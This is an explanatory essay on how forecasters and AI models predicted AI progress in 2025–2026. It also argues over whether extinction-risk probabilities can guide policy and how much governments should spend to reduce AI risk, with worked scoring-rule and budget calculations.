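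The revenue forecast was much worse. Its starting figure was out of date, since the companies' combined revenue had already reached a rate of about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. The respondents expected more of AI than almost anyone, yet they underestimated how much customers would spend on it.

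OpenAI rates the risk that its models help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise this rating from "medium" to "high", which it did within the year. Many had doubted that a model could meaningfully help a person with only basic training.

### The expert panel and the maths problem

The institute's expert panel, which began in the summer of 2025, draws on a broader range of opinion and has so far expected slower progress. Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about AI, checks some of its forecasts against results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and most other members expected less. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench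 Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the panel's average. AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

The panel's spring forecast of about three and a half hours for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 also looks too low. By October, Todd thought six hours was on track.

The errors on adoption were smaller. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. Todd's figure is higher than the range Narayanan uses for work hours, perhaps because it is more recent or because the two measures differ. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

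Todd offers two explanations for these misses, drawn mostly from personal experience. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell between the faster trend and the slower one. Todd also misread percentages. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to rise from 10% to 20% as from 2% to 4%. The doubling can't continue up to 100%, but in the lower part of the range, a forecaster who adds points instead of multiplying will soon predict scores that are too low.

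The largest miss was in mathematics. In the newest edition of the survey of AI researchers, from December 2024, more than 1,000 people who had published at top conferences estimated when AI would solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer, according to Todd, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem on the motion of fluids. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

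Some forecasts from the earlier editions of the survey have held up better. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander, a writer on forecasting, lightheartedly credits the 352 experts whom Katja Grace surveyed in 2016 with predicting the AI revolution. The 2,778 researchers whom Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed in 2023 gave several practical milestones at least an even chance of being reached by 2028. One was for AI to fine-tune a language model (train it further for a new purpose) without help. AI probably reached this milestone early, because in 2025 it passed the human level on RE-Bench, a benchmark whose tasks include fine-tuning.

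A forecaster who expects to have an earlier date next year should adopt that date now. If forecasts already took account of everything known, later revisions should therefore go in both directions about equally often. Yet the researchers' median dates became much earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and Sarma and colleagues find the same shift in prediction markets and in models based on computing power. One such revision could be a reasonable response to a surprise like ChatGPT, but a long run of them in the same direction suggests that forecasters were slow to take account of new evidence.

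Members of the institute's panel have revised their views less sharply. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, they estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters underestimated AI more than the experts did in the tournament, but on some questions they now expect faster progress. Their median date for AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

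### Weddings, revenue and votes

A high test score doesn't show that an AI can do a practical task such as organising a party. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third among the 421 entrants in the survey for 2025, published ten predictions about what AI could do by the end of the year. Cotra gave five easier tasks a chance of about 80% each and five harder ones about 20%, then checked all ten predictions in August. *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026) reports that AI had already matched a ten-year-old at a Pokémon game and had probably made a passable visual novel from a one-paragraph request. Whether AI could get a paper into a top mathematics journal was less clear than Cotra had first thought.

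Cotra couldn't find a clear case of AI organising a child's birthday party for 20 guests from start to finish, although this was one of the easier tasks. Organising a wedding for 100, one of the harder tasks, looked a long way off. Cotra attributes this to poor reliability and judgement, which matter more when a project depends on real-world arrangements such as catering. These examples are small, but they involve the kind of work that forecasts of mass unemployment assume AI will take over.

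AI company leaders have also been publicly optimistic about how AI's abilities would translate into use. In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks that forecast as missed. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, it counts four as misses and one, the Olympiad gold medal, as a hit. But the Ledger selects the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most. It also grades Altman's forecast as a yes-or-no claim, though he wrote only that this "may" happen.

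Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. The Ledger counts this as missed too, and for code in general that seems right. But Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's own code contributions in September. So for one company that makes the technology, the 90% forecast came true about a year late. This fits Todd's suggested rule of expecting something in six to eighteen months if a company leader says it will happen in six.

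Even at Anthropic, the figure is weak evidence about jobs. If a programmer writes 100 lines a day and an AI system adds 900 more, AI is writing 90% of the code and the programmer is writing as much as before. The programmer may also spend less time typing and more time checking the AI's code, which changes the job but doesn't eliminate it.

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, so his forecast could still come true by 2030. As of October 2026, Todd saw no large effect on employment or GDP. Most forecasters had expected little change this soon, including some who expect enormous changes later.

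Fears about elections could be checked sooner. In January 2024, with national votes coming in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and AI-made fakes were a large part of the worry. Before the New Hampshire primary that month, voters received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. But Meta reported in December that AI content had made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around that year's major elections.

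Meta has an interest in reporting a low number, fact-checkers can't see most private messages, and one well-timed fake could have a large effect even if the overall share is small. Even so, a flood of fakes should have been visible in such data, and it wasn't. Preparation by platforms and officials may have helped, but deepfakes may also have added little because ordinary lies and misleading edits were already easy to produce.

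### What 2026 was supposed to look like

The same division between technology and politics appears in one forecaster's work. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story called "What 2026 Looks Like" during a weekend workshop. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews the story's claims and finds that the technical ones mostly held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

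Kokotajlo foresaw that programs that predict text would become chatbots, that the chatbots would write notes to themselves while working on a problem, and that developers would then build agents and teams of agents from them. In his story, companies earned enough by 2023 to pay for training runs costing over $100 million. He put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5×10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which was about right. He also described chatbots talking about their feelings and companies deciding what the chatbots should say about them.

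The story's political forecasts were much less accurate. Kokotajlo expected a great surge of AI propaganda and now says, "I think I basically missed this", though he adds that there was a surge, smaller than feared. The internet didn't split into the separate ideological territories the story described, one of which was run by a Christian coalition. AI censorship and personalised feeds also didn't sort people into bubbles in the way it described, and Kokotajlo thinks the forecast that AI would talk people into new political views was probably just wrong.

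Nardo's explanation is that technical forecasters can take a trend on a graph seriously even when it points to a strange outcome, and there is no such graph for politics. This fits the tournament, where it was so hard to beat a forecast that extended the trend. It also fits *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. Overall, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, according to Todd, but the Chinese government hasn't merged the country's AI laboratories, as the scenario predicted it would by mid-2026.

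Revenue is as much a social fact as a technical one, and forecasters badly underestimated it even though it followed a clear trend. In the scenario, the leading company had revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. A trend therefore seems to help only if forecasters are willing to extrapolate it all the way.

Selection is also a problem. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers went back to Kokotajlo's story because so much of it had come true. Its technical successes are too specific to be luck alone, but they would be stronger evidence if someone had singled out Kokotajlo in advance. Selection has less effect on the contrast between the technical and political claims, since both come from the same story. That contrast matters because, as Nardo points out, the next few years may depend more on politics, such as whether the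 United States and China negotiate or whom voters blame if AI takes their jobs.

### When AI does the forecasting

AI systems have also become very good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores people and AI systems on their answers to questions about the near future. In an earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute extrapolated that AI would catch up with superforecasters in November 2026. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems' scores were already statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters.

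*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports forecasting scores on a scale where someone who is always certain and always right gets 100, and someone who says 50% to everything gets 50. Superforecasters get 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. A forecaster who gave every correct answer a probability of 68.9% would also get 68.9, and would have a Brier score of about 0.097.

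Parity on these scores rests on a comparison that is not entirely fair. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, so the institute is comparing today's AI with people who answered different questions at that time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an obvious interest in making this objection, but the institute concedes that its adjustment for the difference becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

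Another complaint is that entrants can see the current market price for the questions ForecastBench takes from prediction markets. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, finds that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August beat that price by a convincing margin, and 442 did worse. An entrant could therefore have placed near the top of this part of the ranking by copying the price. The same applies to the superforecasters, so it doesn't put them ahead of the machines, but it makes these questions a weaker test of judgement for both.

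Other contests show the same trend slightly later. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in July that the best AI systems would score about 31 on Metaculus, against 36 for the top professionals. By November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equalled or beat the best people on traditional questions, both on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't *meaningfully* outperform trained people at forecasting political events still holds, but a little more improvement in AI could refute it.

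A ministry would mostly want to ask conditional questions, such as what would happen if it passed a law. When the institute tested such questions in about 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Even a correct answer could mislead. If parliaments tend to pass AI safety laws after a series of accidents, a forecaster may correctly say that accidents will be more common in countries with such a law, although the law reduces them. Alexander describes how researchers at the institute test whether AI can tell correlation from causation. They use Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Nobody knows yet how well success in the game will carry over to real countries.

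Like human forecasters, AI forecasters do poorly on questions about AI itself. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and that AI solved one within months. Long-range AI forecasts remain untested because a system can join ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after it submits its forecasts, long before a question about 2050 can be resolved. A benchmark made up of ordinary questions also contains too few very rare events to show whether an AI system that gives a 0.1% chance should have given 1%.

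## What a forecaster's record says about a rare catastrophe

A forecaster's good score on ordinary questions would help a government worried about extinction only if the same skill applied to very unlikely events. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can show that it does. They object to governments relying on estimates of the chance of extinction from AI, but not to people making such estimates as an academic exercise or to guide a company's own decisions.

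A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can point to the record of similar cases, deduce the probability from a theory, or ask to be trusted because their past forecasts were accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these works for AI.

### Similar cases and theories

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues write in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that the most common way to measure a risk is to count how often the bad outcome occurs in a well-defined set of outcomes. An American's annual risk of dying in a flood, for instance, is about 1 in 8 million. Forecasters call the set of outcomes a reference class, and they usually have some choice about which one to use. A car insurer can group drivers by city, age or type of car, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the resulting estimates might differ by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate.

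Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave superforecasters their name, has defended using similar past events to forecast ones that look unique. No country had left the euro when Greece seemed about to do so in 2015, but a forecaster could have looked at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For extinction from AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things forecasters are unsure about.

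Asteroids make a useful contrast because scientists can estimate how often large impacts happen, even though nobody has seen one. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency depends on energy, then extrapolate to larger ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Anyone who doubts the frequency model can test it, because it also predicts how many small impacts there should be in the next few years.

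A long record isn't enough to forecast a rare catastrophe without a theory that explains why the pattern should continue. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extends a trend fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to the point where a single attack kills everyone. This gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction within 50 years, but if the line curved very slightly downwards beyond the data, the chance would be at least a thousand times smaller.

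Even for asteroids, as titotal points out, nobody can reliably estimate whether people would manage to deflect a large one. But analysts can at least calculate the risk if nobody does anything. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that AI has no such baseline. Without human activity there would be no AI at all, and companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of making a product. A government given only a "3% chance of extinction" therefore can't tell how much safety work the forecaster expects other people to do.

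### Skill at a different task

That leaves the forecaster's past record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who is very good at predicting elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. That person's record on elections gives us no reason to believe the prediction about aliens.

Tetlock has conceded part of this point. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), which he wrote with Lu and Mellers in reply to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb, explains that superforecasters succeeded on questions whose writers judged the event to be between 10% and 90% likely. The three see sound statistical reasons to expect their methods for improving forecasts to help less as events become rarer.

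An overall score can also hide skill at forecasting rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test with 50 questions that are like coin flips and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster foresees every rare event but knows nothing about the coin flips, and gets a Brier score of 0.125 (lower is better). Another knows nothing about the rare events but improves the score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, and gets about 0.10 overall. A ministry that chose by overall score would hire the second forecaster to assess catastrophes, even though the first is better at foreseeing rare events.

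### How many questions would it take?

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that the apparent remedy, testing people on rare events, is hopeless, and that a habit of overestimating tiny risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

Suppose forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows them too but never gives a forecast below a floor, ε, of 1%. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, F says 0.01% and G says 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. How many questions must they both answer before F has a 95% chance of outscoring G?

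The number of questions needed to tell F from G depends partly on the scoring rule. Besides the Brier score, Narayanan and Kapoor consider the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Higher is better, and a forecaster who called an event impossible gets minus infinity if it happens. F and G differ on only a fraction ε of the questions. On those questions, F's average advantage is of the order of ε under the log score and ε² under the Brier score, so over all questions it is of the order of ε² and ε³ respectively. Luck makes the scores vary much more than this, with a variance of about 0.1 per question. The number of questions needed is roughly the variance divided by the square of the average advantage over all questions, which is of the order of 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. With a floor of 1%, that is of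 the order of a hundred million questions for the log score and a trillion for the Brier score.

These figures assume that F and G answer *different* questions, so luck affects their scores independently. In most tournaments, everyone can answer the same questions. F and G would then give the same forecast on 99 questions in 100, and luck on those questions would not affect the gap between their scores. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) derives the variance of the gap between two people's Brier scores when they answer the same questions. This variance is proportional to the square of the difference between their forecasts.

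The same idea works for the log score. Take a question whose true probability, p, is below ε. If the event doesn't happen, F gains about ε − p on G. If it does happen, F falls behind by ln(ε/p), because G gave it a higher chance. F's expected gain is therefore about

(ε − p) − p ln(ε/p)

If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and ε, the first term averages ε/2 and the second ε/4, so F gains the difference, ε/4, per question on average. Nearly all the variance comes from the few events that happen. This variance is the average of p[ln(ε/p)]², which is also ε/4.

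After n such questions, F's lead has a mean of nε/4 and a standard deviation of √(nε/4). F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the mean is 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which happens when

nε/4 = 1.645² ≈ 2.71

so n is about 10.8/ε. With a floor of 1%, that is about 1,080 questions. If the true probabilities are spread all the way from 0 to 1, only one question in 100 is of this kind, and the total rises to about 108,000.

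| Scoring rule | Different questions, probabilities from 0 to 1 | Same questions, probabilities from 0 to 1 | Same questions, all probabilities below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | order of 100 million | about 108,000 | about 1,080 |
| Brier score | order of 1 trillion | about 81,000 | about 810 |

The Brier score looked ten thousand times worse than the log score, but it needs slightly fewer questions here because the chance variation in scores shrinks along with F's advantage. The calculation assumes that this variation follows a bell curve, which is only roughly right when about five of the 1,080 events will happen. An exact calculation that accounts for the skew raises the number of questions needed with the log score to about 1,400.

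People who disagree about AI are often further apart than F and G. Narayanan and Kapoor mention one forecaster who says 1% and another who says one in a million. Suppose the two disagreed this much about every event in a whole class. If nothing happened in 300 independent cases, that would count against the first forecaster, whose 1% estimate implies only a 5% chance of such a run.

So the arithmetic is much less of an obstacle than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. It is much harder to find a thousand independent questions that resemble an AI catastrophe. Forecasts of dam failures, coups and bank collapses could show whether somebody tends to exaggerate small risks, but not whether the same person understands superintelligence. Questions about AI accidents are more similar to an AI catastrophe, but they aren't independent. A thousand of them about 2027 would depend on the same few companies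 and the same pace of progress, so one surprise could decide hundreds at once.

### Rare events in simulated cities

Researchers can make up for part of this shortage with simulations. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran 15 cities in an open-source version of the computer game SimCity, paused each at two points, and replayed what came next 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a disaster strikes in 12 of the 1,000 replays, its probability is about 1.2%. Nobody can measure a probability this way in the real world. In the simulation, the researchers can use it to grade a forecast without waiting for luck to even out.

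Researchers asked 24 AI models to forecast 940 events with probabilities of 5% or less. The events' true average probability was 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. The more capable models overestimated less, but none did better than a constant forecast of 5%.

Lee and colleagues detected this habit, which Narayanan and Kapoor called undetectable. Their result doesn't show that people exaggerate the danger of AI, or even that AI models exaggerate real dangers. The researchers ran most of the models with as little reasoning as the settings allowed, and the size of the error depended on how they asked the questions. Simulators are also simpler than the real world.

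The models did make one error in both settings, but it was to underestimate rather than exaggerate. The researchers asked them for a level that a quantity had only a 25% chance of exceeding. The results exceeded that level 56% of the time in the strategy game Freeciv at 150 turns ahead, and 82% of the time in American measles records from 1928 to 1962 at 20 weeks ahead. A forecaster can apparently exaggerate rare disasters and still underestimate how far something will spread.

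### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Simulated replays can't be used to score forecasts on "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" The 2022 tournament instead rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing forecasters with good records into separate groups and paying each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median.

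Forecasters rewarded for matching one another could agree on an easy answer. Asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, they could all say zero, skip the research and collect the prize. Karger and colleagues argue that this fails if everyone knows that at least one participant will do the research honestly, and everyone expects others who do it to reach the same conclusion. The best way to match that participant is then to do the research too.

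In a June 2021 test of reciprocal scoring, 1,284 people recruited online answered ten questions about things like Covid cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of the month. One group competed for prizes based on Brier scores, which compare forecasts with actual outcomes. Another competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group knew that accuracy wouldn't count. On a scale where lower is better, the median errors were −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group, so reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring people against actual outcomes.

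Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that this wasn't quite a test of forecasters predicting one another. Participants were trying to match superforecasters, whom they probably expected to be nearly right, so they had good reason to look for the truth. Equally skilled people predicting one another might behave differently. They might also withhold information that only they have, since it is unlikely to affect the other group's median. Karger and colleagues recommend large groups for this reason. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

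Adding more forecasters doesn't reduce a bias they all share. Suppose each person's research leads them to θ + b plus random error, where θ is the true answer and b is the shared bias. When the organisers subtract one forecast from another, b cancels out, so the forecasters are paid just as well for agreeing on θ + b as for agreeing on θ. Karger and colleagues' proof that honest effort leads to the truth assumes that b is zero.

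For extinction, b could be enormous. titotal discusses a survey that asked college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2%. When researchers showed people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked for a "1-in-X" chance, the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. Experts may be less easily swayed, but forecasters who all answer in percentages could agree closely and all be wrong. Published estimates can also make forecasters agree. Narayanan and Kapoor expect participants in future tournaments to start from the 2022 medians, since those are the obvious guess about what everyone else will say.

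Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding honesty when nobody can check the answer, and found the evidence for them too sparse and weak to recommend using them in policy yet. Lehmann also describes a somewhat encouraging 2025 experiment by Atanasov and colleagues, in which a related scheme improved judgements of low-probability events about as much as Brier scoring did. Reciprocal scoring therefore seems a reasonable way to make people work harder on a question, but it can't supply evidence that none of them has.

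### The case for stating a number anyway

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. Hickman, who works for Metaculus, points out that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts when they call a risk "negligible" or "very unlikely", and that readers interpret such words very differently.

Probability estimates also show how people would respond to news. In Hickman's example, a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and an alarmed person puts it at 10%. They also estimate the chance that AI will help someone carry out a cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic puts this at 1% and the alarmed person at 80%. After such an attack happens, the sceptic raises the estimated chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand, while the alarmed person raises it only to 10.2%.

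The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's initial estimate. The inconsistency helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said "negligible".

Hickman's real example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus opened a question about it on 11 December 2021, and within days the forecasters' combined estimate was 34%. It reached 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. A government that relied on these estimates would have been better prepared than one that relied on the headlines. Unlike extinction from AI, however, the invasion had many precedents, troops were visibly gathering beforehand,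 and the question was settled within eleven weeks.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Hickman thinks we can learn whom to trust by noticing whom AI repeatedly surprises. That seems right for forecasts of AI progress, but scores on short-run forecasts from the 2022 tournament didn't help the Forecasting Research Institute choose between estimates of extinction risk.

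### Unreliable in which direction?

Nobody can know that the risk is small if it can't be estimated. The first reader to comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made this point about their conclusion that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high.

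Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to think the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about extinction. They add that the log score penalizes a forecast of zero so severely that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range.

The point about selection is fair, but both groups in the tournament badly underestimated AI progress. The point about the log score is weaker. If a forecaster finds a chance of 1 in 10 and a chance of 1 in 10,000 equally plausible, the forecast with the best expected score is their average, about 5%, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note. That isn't an exaggeration, though it may look alarmist beside 1 in 10,000. The average is the right number for an official who wants to multiply the probability by the size of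 the loss.

Tetlock and colleagues raise the same kind of objection against people who want to ban anything that could cause a catastrophe. Someone can tell a worst-case story about almost any technology, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. A government can't act on all of these stories, and when it decides which ones to take seriously, it is judging how probable they are, even if it doesn't write down a number.

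### Reasons the public can inspect

Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument about legitimacy, which would hold even if forecasters were very good at predicting rare catastrophes. They argue that in a liberal democracy the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. When a government restricts the release of open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, it burdens particular companies and users. It owes them an explanation, and a forecast of a 3% chance of catastrophe is not enough to provide it.

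Suppose a forecaster had answered thousands of questions about rare events, had been right about all the probabilities, and now gave a 5% chance of extinction without being able to say why. An investor could sensibly act on that estimate, but in Narayanan and Kapoor's view, a government still couldn't use it to justify a ban, because the people affected would have no reasoning to examine or dispute.

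They ask for a reason, though, and a reason needn't include a probability. A regulator could publish test results in which a model helped amateurs make a pathogen, or explain that developers have no reliable way to check a model's goals. Citizens could examine both, even if nobody could say how likely a catastrophe was. The argument is also weaker against public spending on research than against bans, because research spending takes some of taxpayers' money but doesn't force anyone to stop what they are doing.

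Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so they set aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the risk. But reasonable people also reject the belief that the risk is negligible, and if a government relies on that belief, companies may expose those people to a danger they never agreed to. Liberal states usually treat freedom as the default and require interference to be justified, as Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, but they also require the builder of a nuclear power station to show that it is safe before it opens. Which rule should apply to AI is a question of political principle that a better forecasting record wouldn't answer.

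## From an uncertain probability to a budget

A government that agrees to spend something on preventing an AI catastrophe still has to decide how much. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, argues for spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases he considers.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, begins with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back their activity to avoid it. Many AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at least that high, so spending a similar share of GDP to reduce it might be worthwhile. Jones treats this only as a benchmark, since there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, adds that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, while a country that makes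 AI safer also protects people in countries that pay nothing.

### The price of a small risk of death

Governments routinely put a price on small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. American agencies estimate it mainly from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

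If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the risk falls within the next two decades, that would justify spending roughly 5% of GDP a year, provided the money removed the whole risk.

It is less clear that people value avoiding extinction at the sum of the values they place on their individual lives. Chevalier looks at what governments spend on defence against asteroids, which could also kill everyone. On a generous count, the United States has spent $3 billion on this since 2015. Chevalier guesses that the spending halved an annual risk to the American population of about 2.4 in a million. Over ten years, that reduction would save about 4,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $750,000 each. By comparison, Jones values a life ten years from now at $7.5 million.

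But low spending doesn't prove that people care so little. In a 2023 survey, 60% of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. Voters can't easily tell whether a government is spending enough on a danger this rare, and each country can hope that another will pay. Both problems seem worse for AI, because people disagree about how likely the danger is and holding back development is expensive.

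### Jones's rule and its baseline

In Jones's model, a society chooses what share of its income, s, to spend on reducing a single risk of extinction that arrives at the end of a period of about ten years. It should go on spending until the last dollar would do as much good if people consumed it instead. This leads to the rule

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of the average American's consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years. Jones uses figures he considers low, 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, and gets 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP.

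The full model allows for the fact that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. In its baseline, the risk is 1%, and even unlimited spending could remove only half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half, which takes the risk from 1% to 0.75%. By the time the danger arrives, a 40-year-old will have lived through a quarter of their remaining years, so Jones lowers the value of a life to $7.5 million, or about 120 years' consumption after discounting. The removable half of the risk is then worth about 0.6 of a year's GDP, since the model treats GDP and consumption as the same. The best share, x, solves

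(1 − x)⁻² = 0.6 × αe^(−αx)

where α = −10 ln(1 − ξ), and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove. The 10 is the number of years. The left side shows how much people miss the last dollar they give up, which is four times as much once they have given up half their income. The right side is what that dollar achieves. With ξ at one half, α is about 6.9, and the two sides are equal when x is 15.8% of GDP a year.

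Halving the risk to 0.5% lowers the best amount to spend to 8.3%, and if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, it falls to 5.9%. The best amount is zero when ξ × 10 × 0.6 is less than 1. That product is 3 in Jones's baseline, so the best amount would be zero if a year's GDP removed a fifth as much of the risk, or if the risk were only 0.1%.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with random values for the uncertain quantities. The risk, for example, ranged from 0% to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. Gilson (2026) reported in January that Jones still recommended at least 1%, or more than $310 billion a year for the United States.

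### Ten years of spending

These percentages are too high because the equation includes the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years would cost about 1.6 years' GDP. By Jones's valuation, eliminating the entire 1% risk would be worth 1.2 years' GDP, and this budget would eliminate a third of it, a reduction worth 0.4 years' GDP.

The mistake is in the units. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, while x is a share of ten years' income. Counting the whole cost means multiplying the left side of the equation by 10, and then even the first dollar spent returns only about 42 cents. In slides from August 2025, Jones describes the baseline as spending a year's GDP to lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person but costs about $85,000.

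The correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so spending 15.8% of GDP is the right response to a 10% risk over the decade. The table below compares the two versions and includes the medians from the 2022 tournament, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100. The 15.8% and 29.5% in the third column are Jones's figures, and the rest are new calculations with the same model.

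| Case | Risk over ten years | Best share of GDP a year, Jones's equation | Best share with all ten years' cost counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.05% | 0 | 0 |
| AI experts' median | 0.4% | about 5% | 0 |
| Jones's baseline | 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| Baseline, also valuing one future generation | 1% | 29.5% | about 5% |
| Higher risk | 5% | about 33% | 8.3% |
| Much higher risk | 10% | about 40% | 15.8% |

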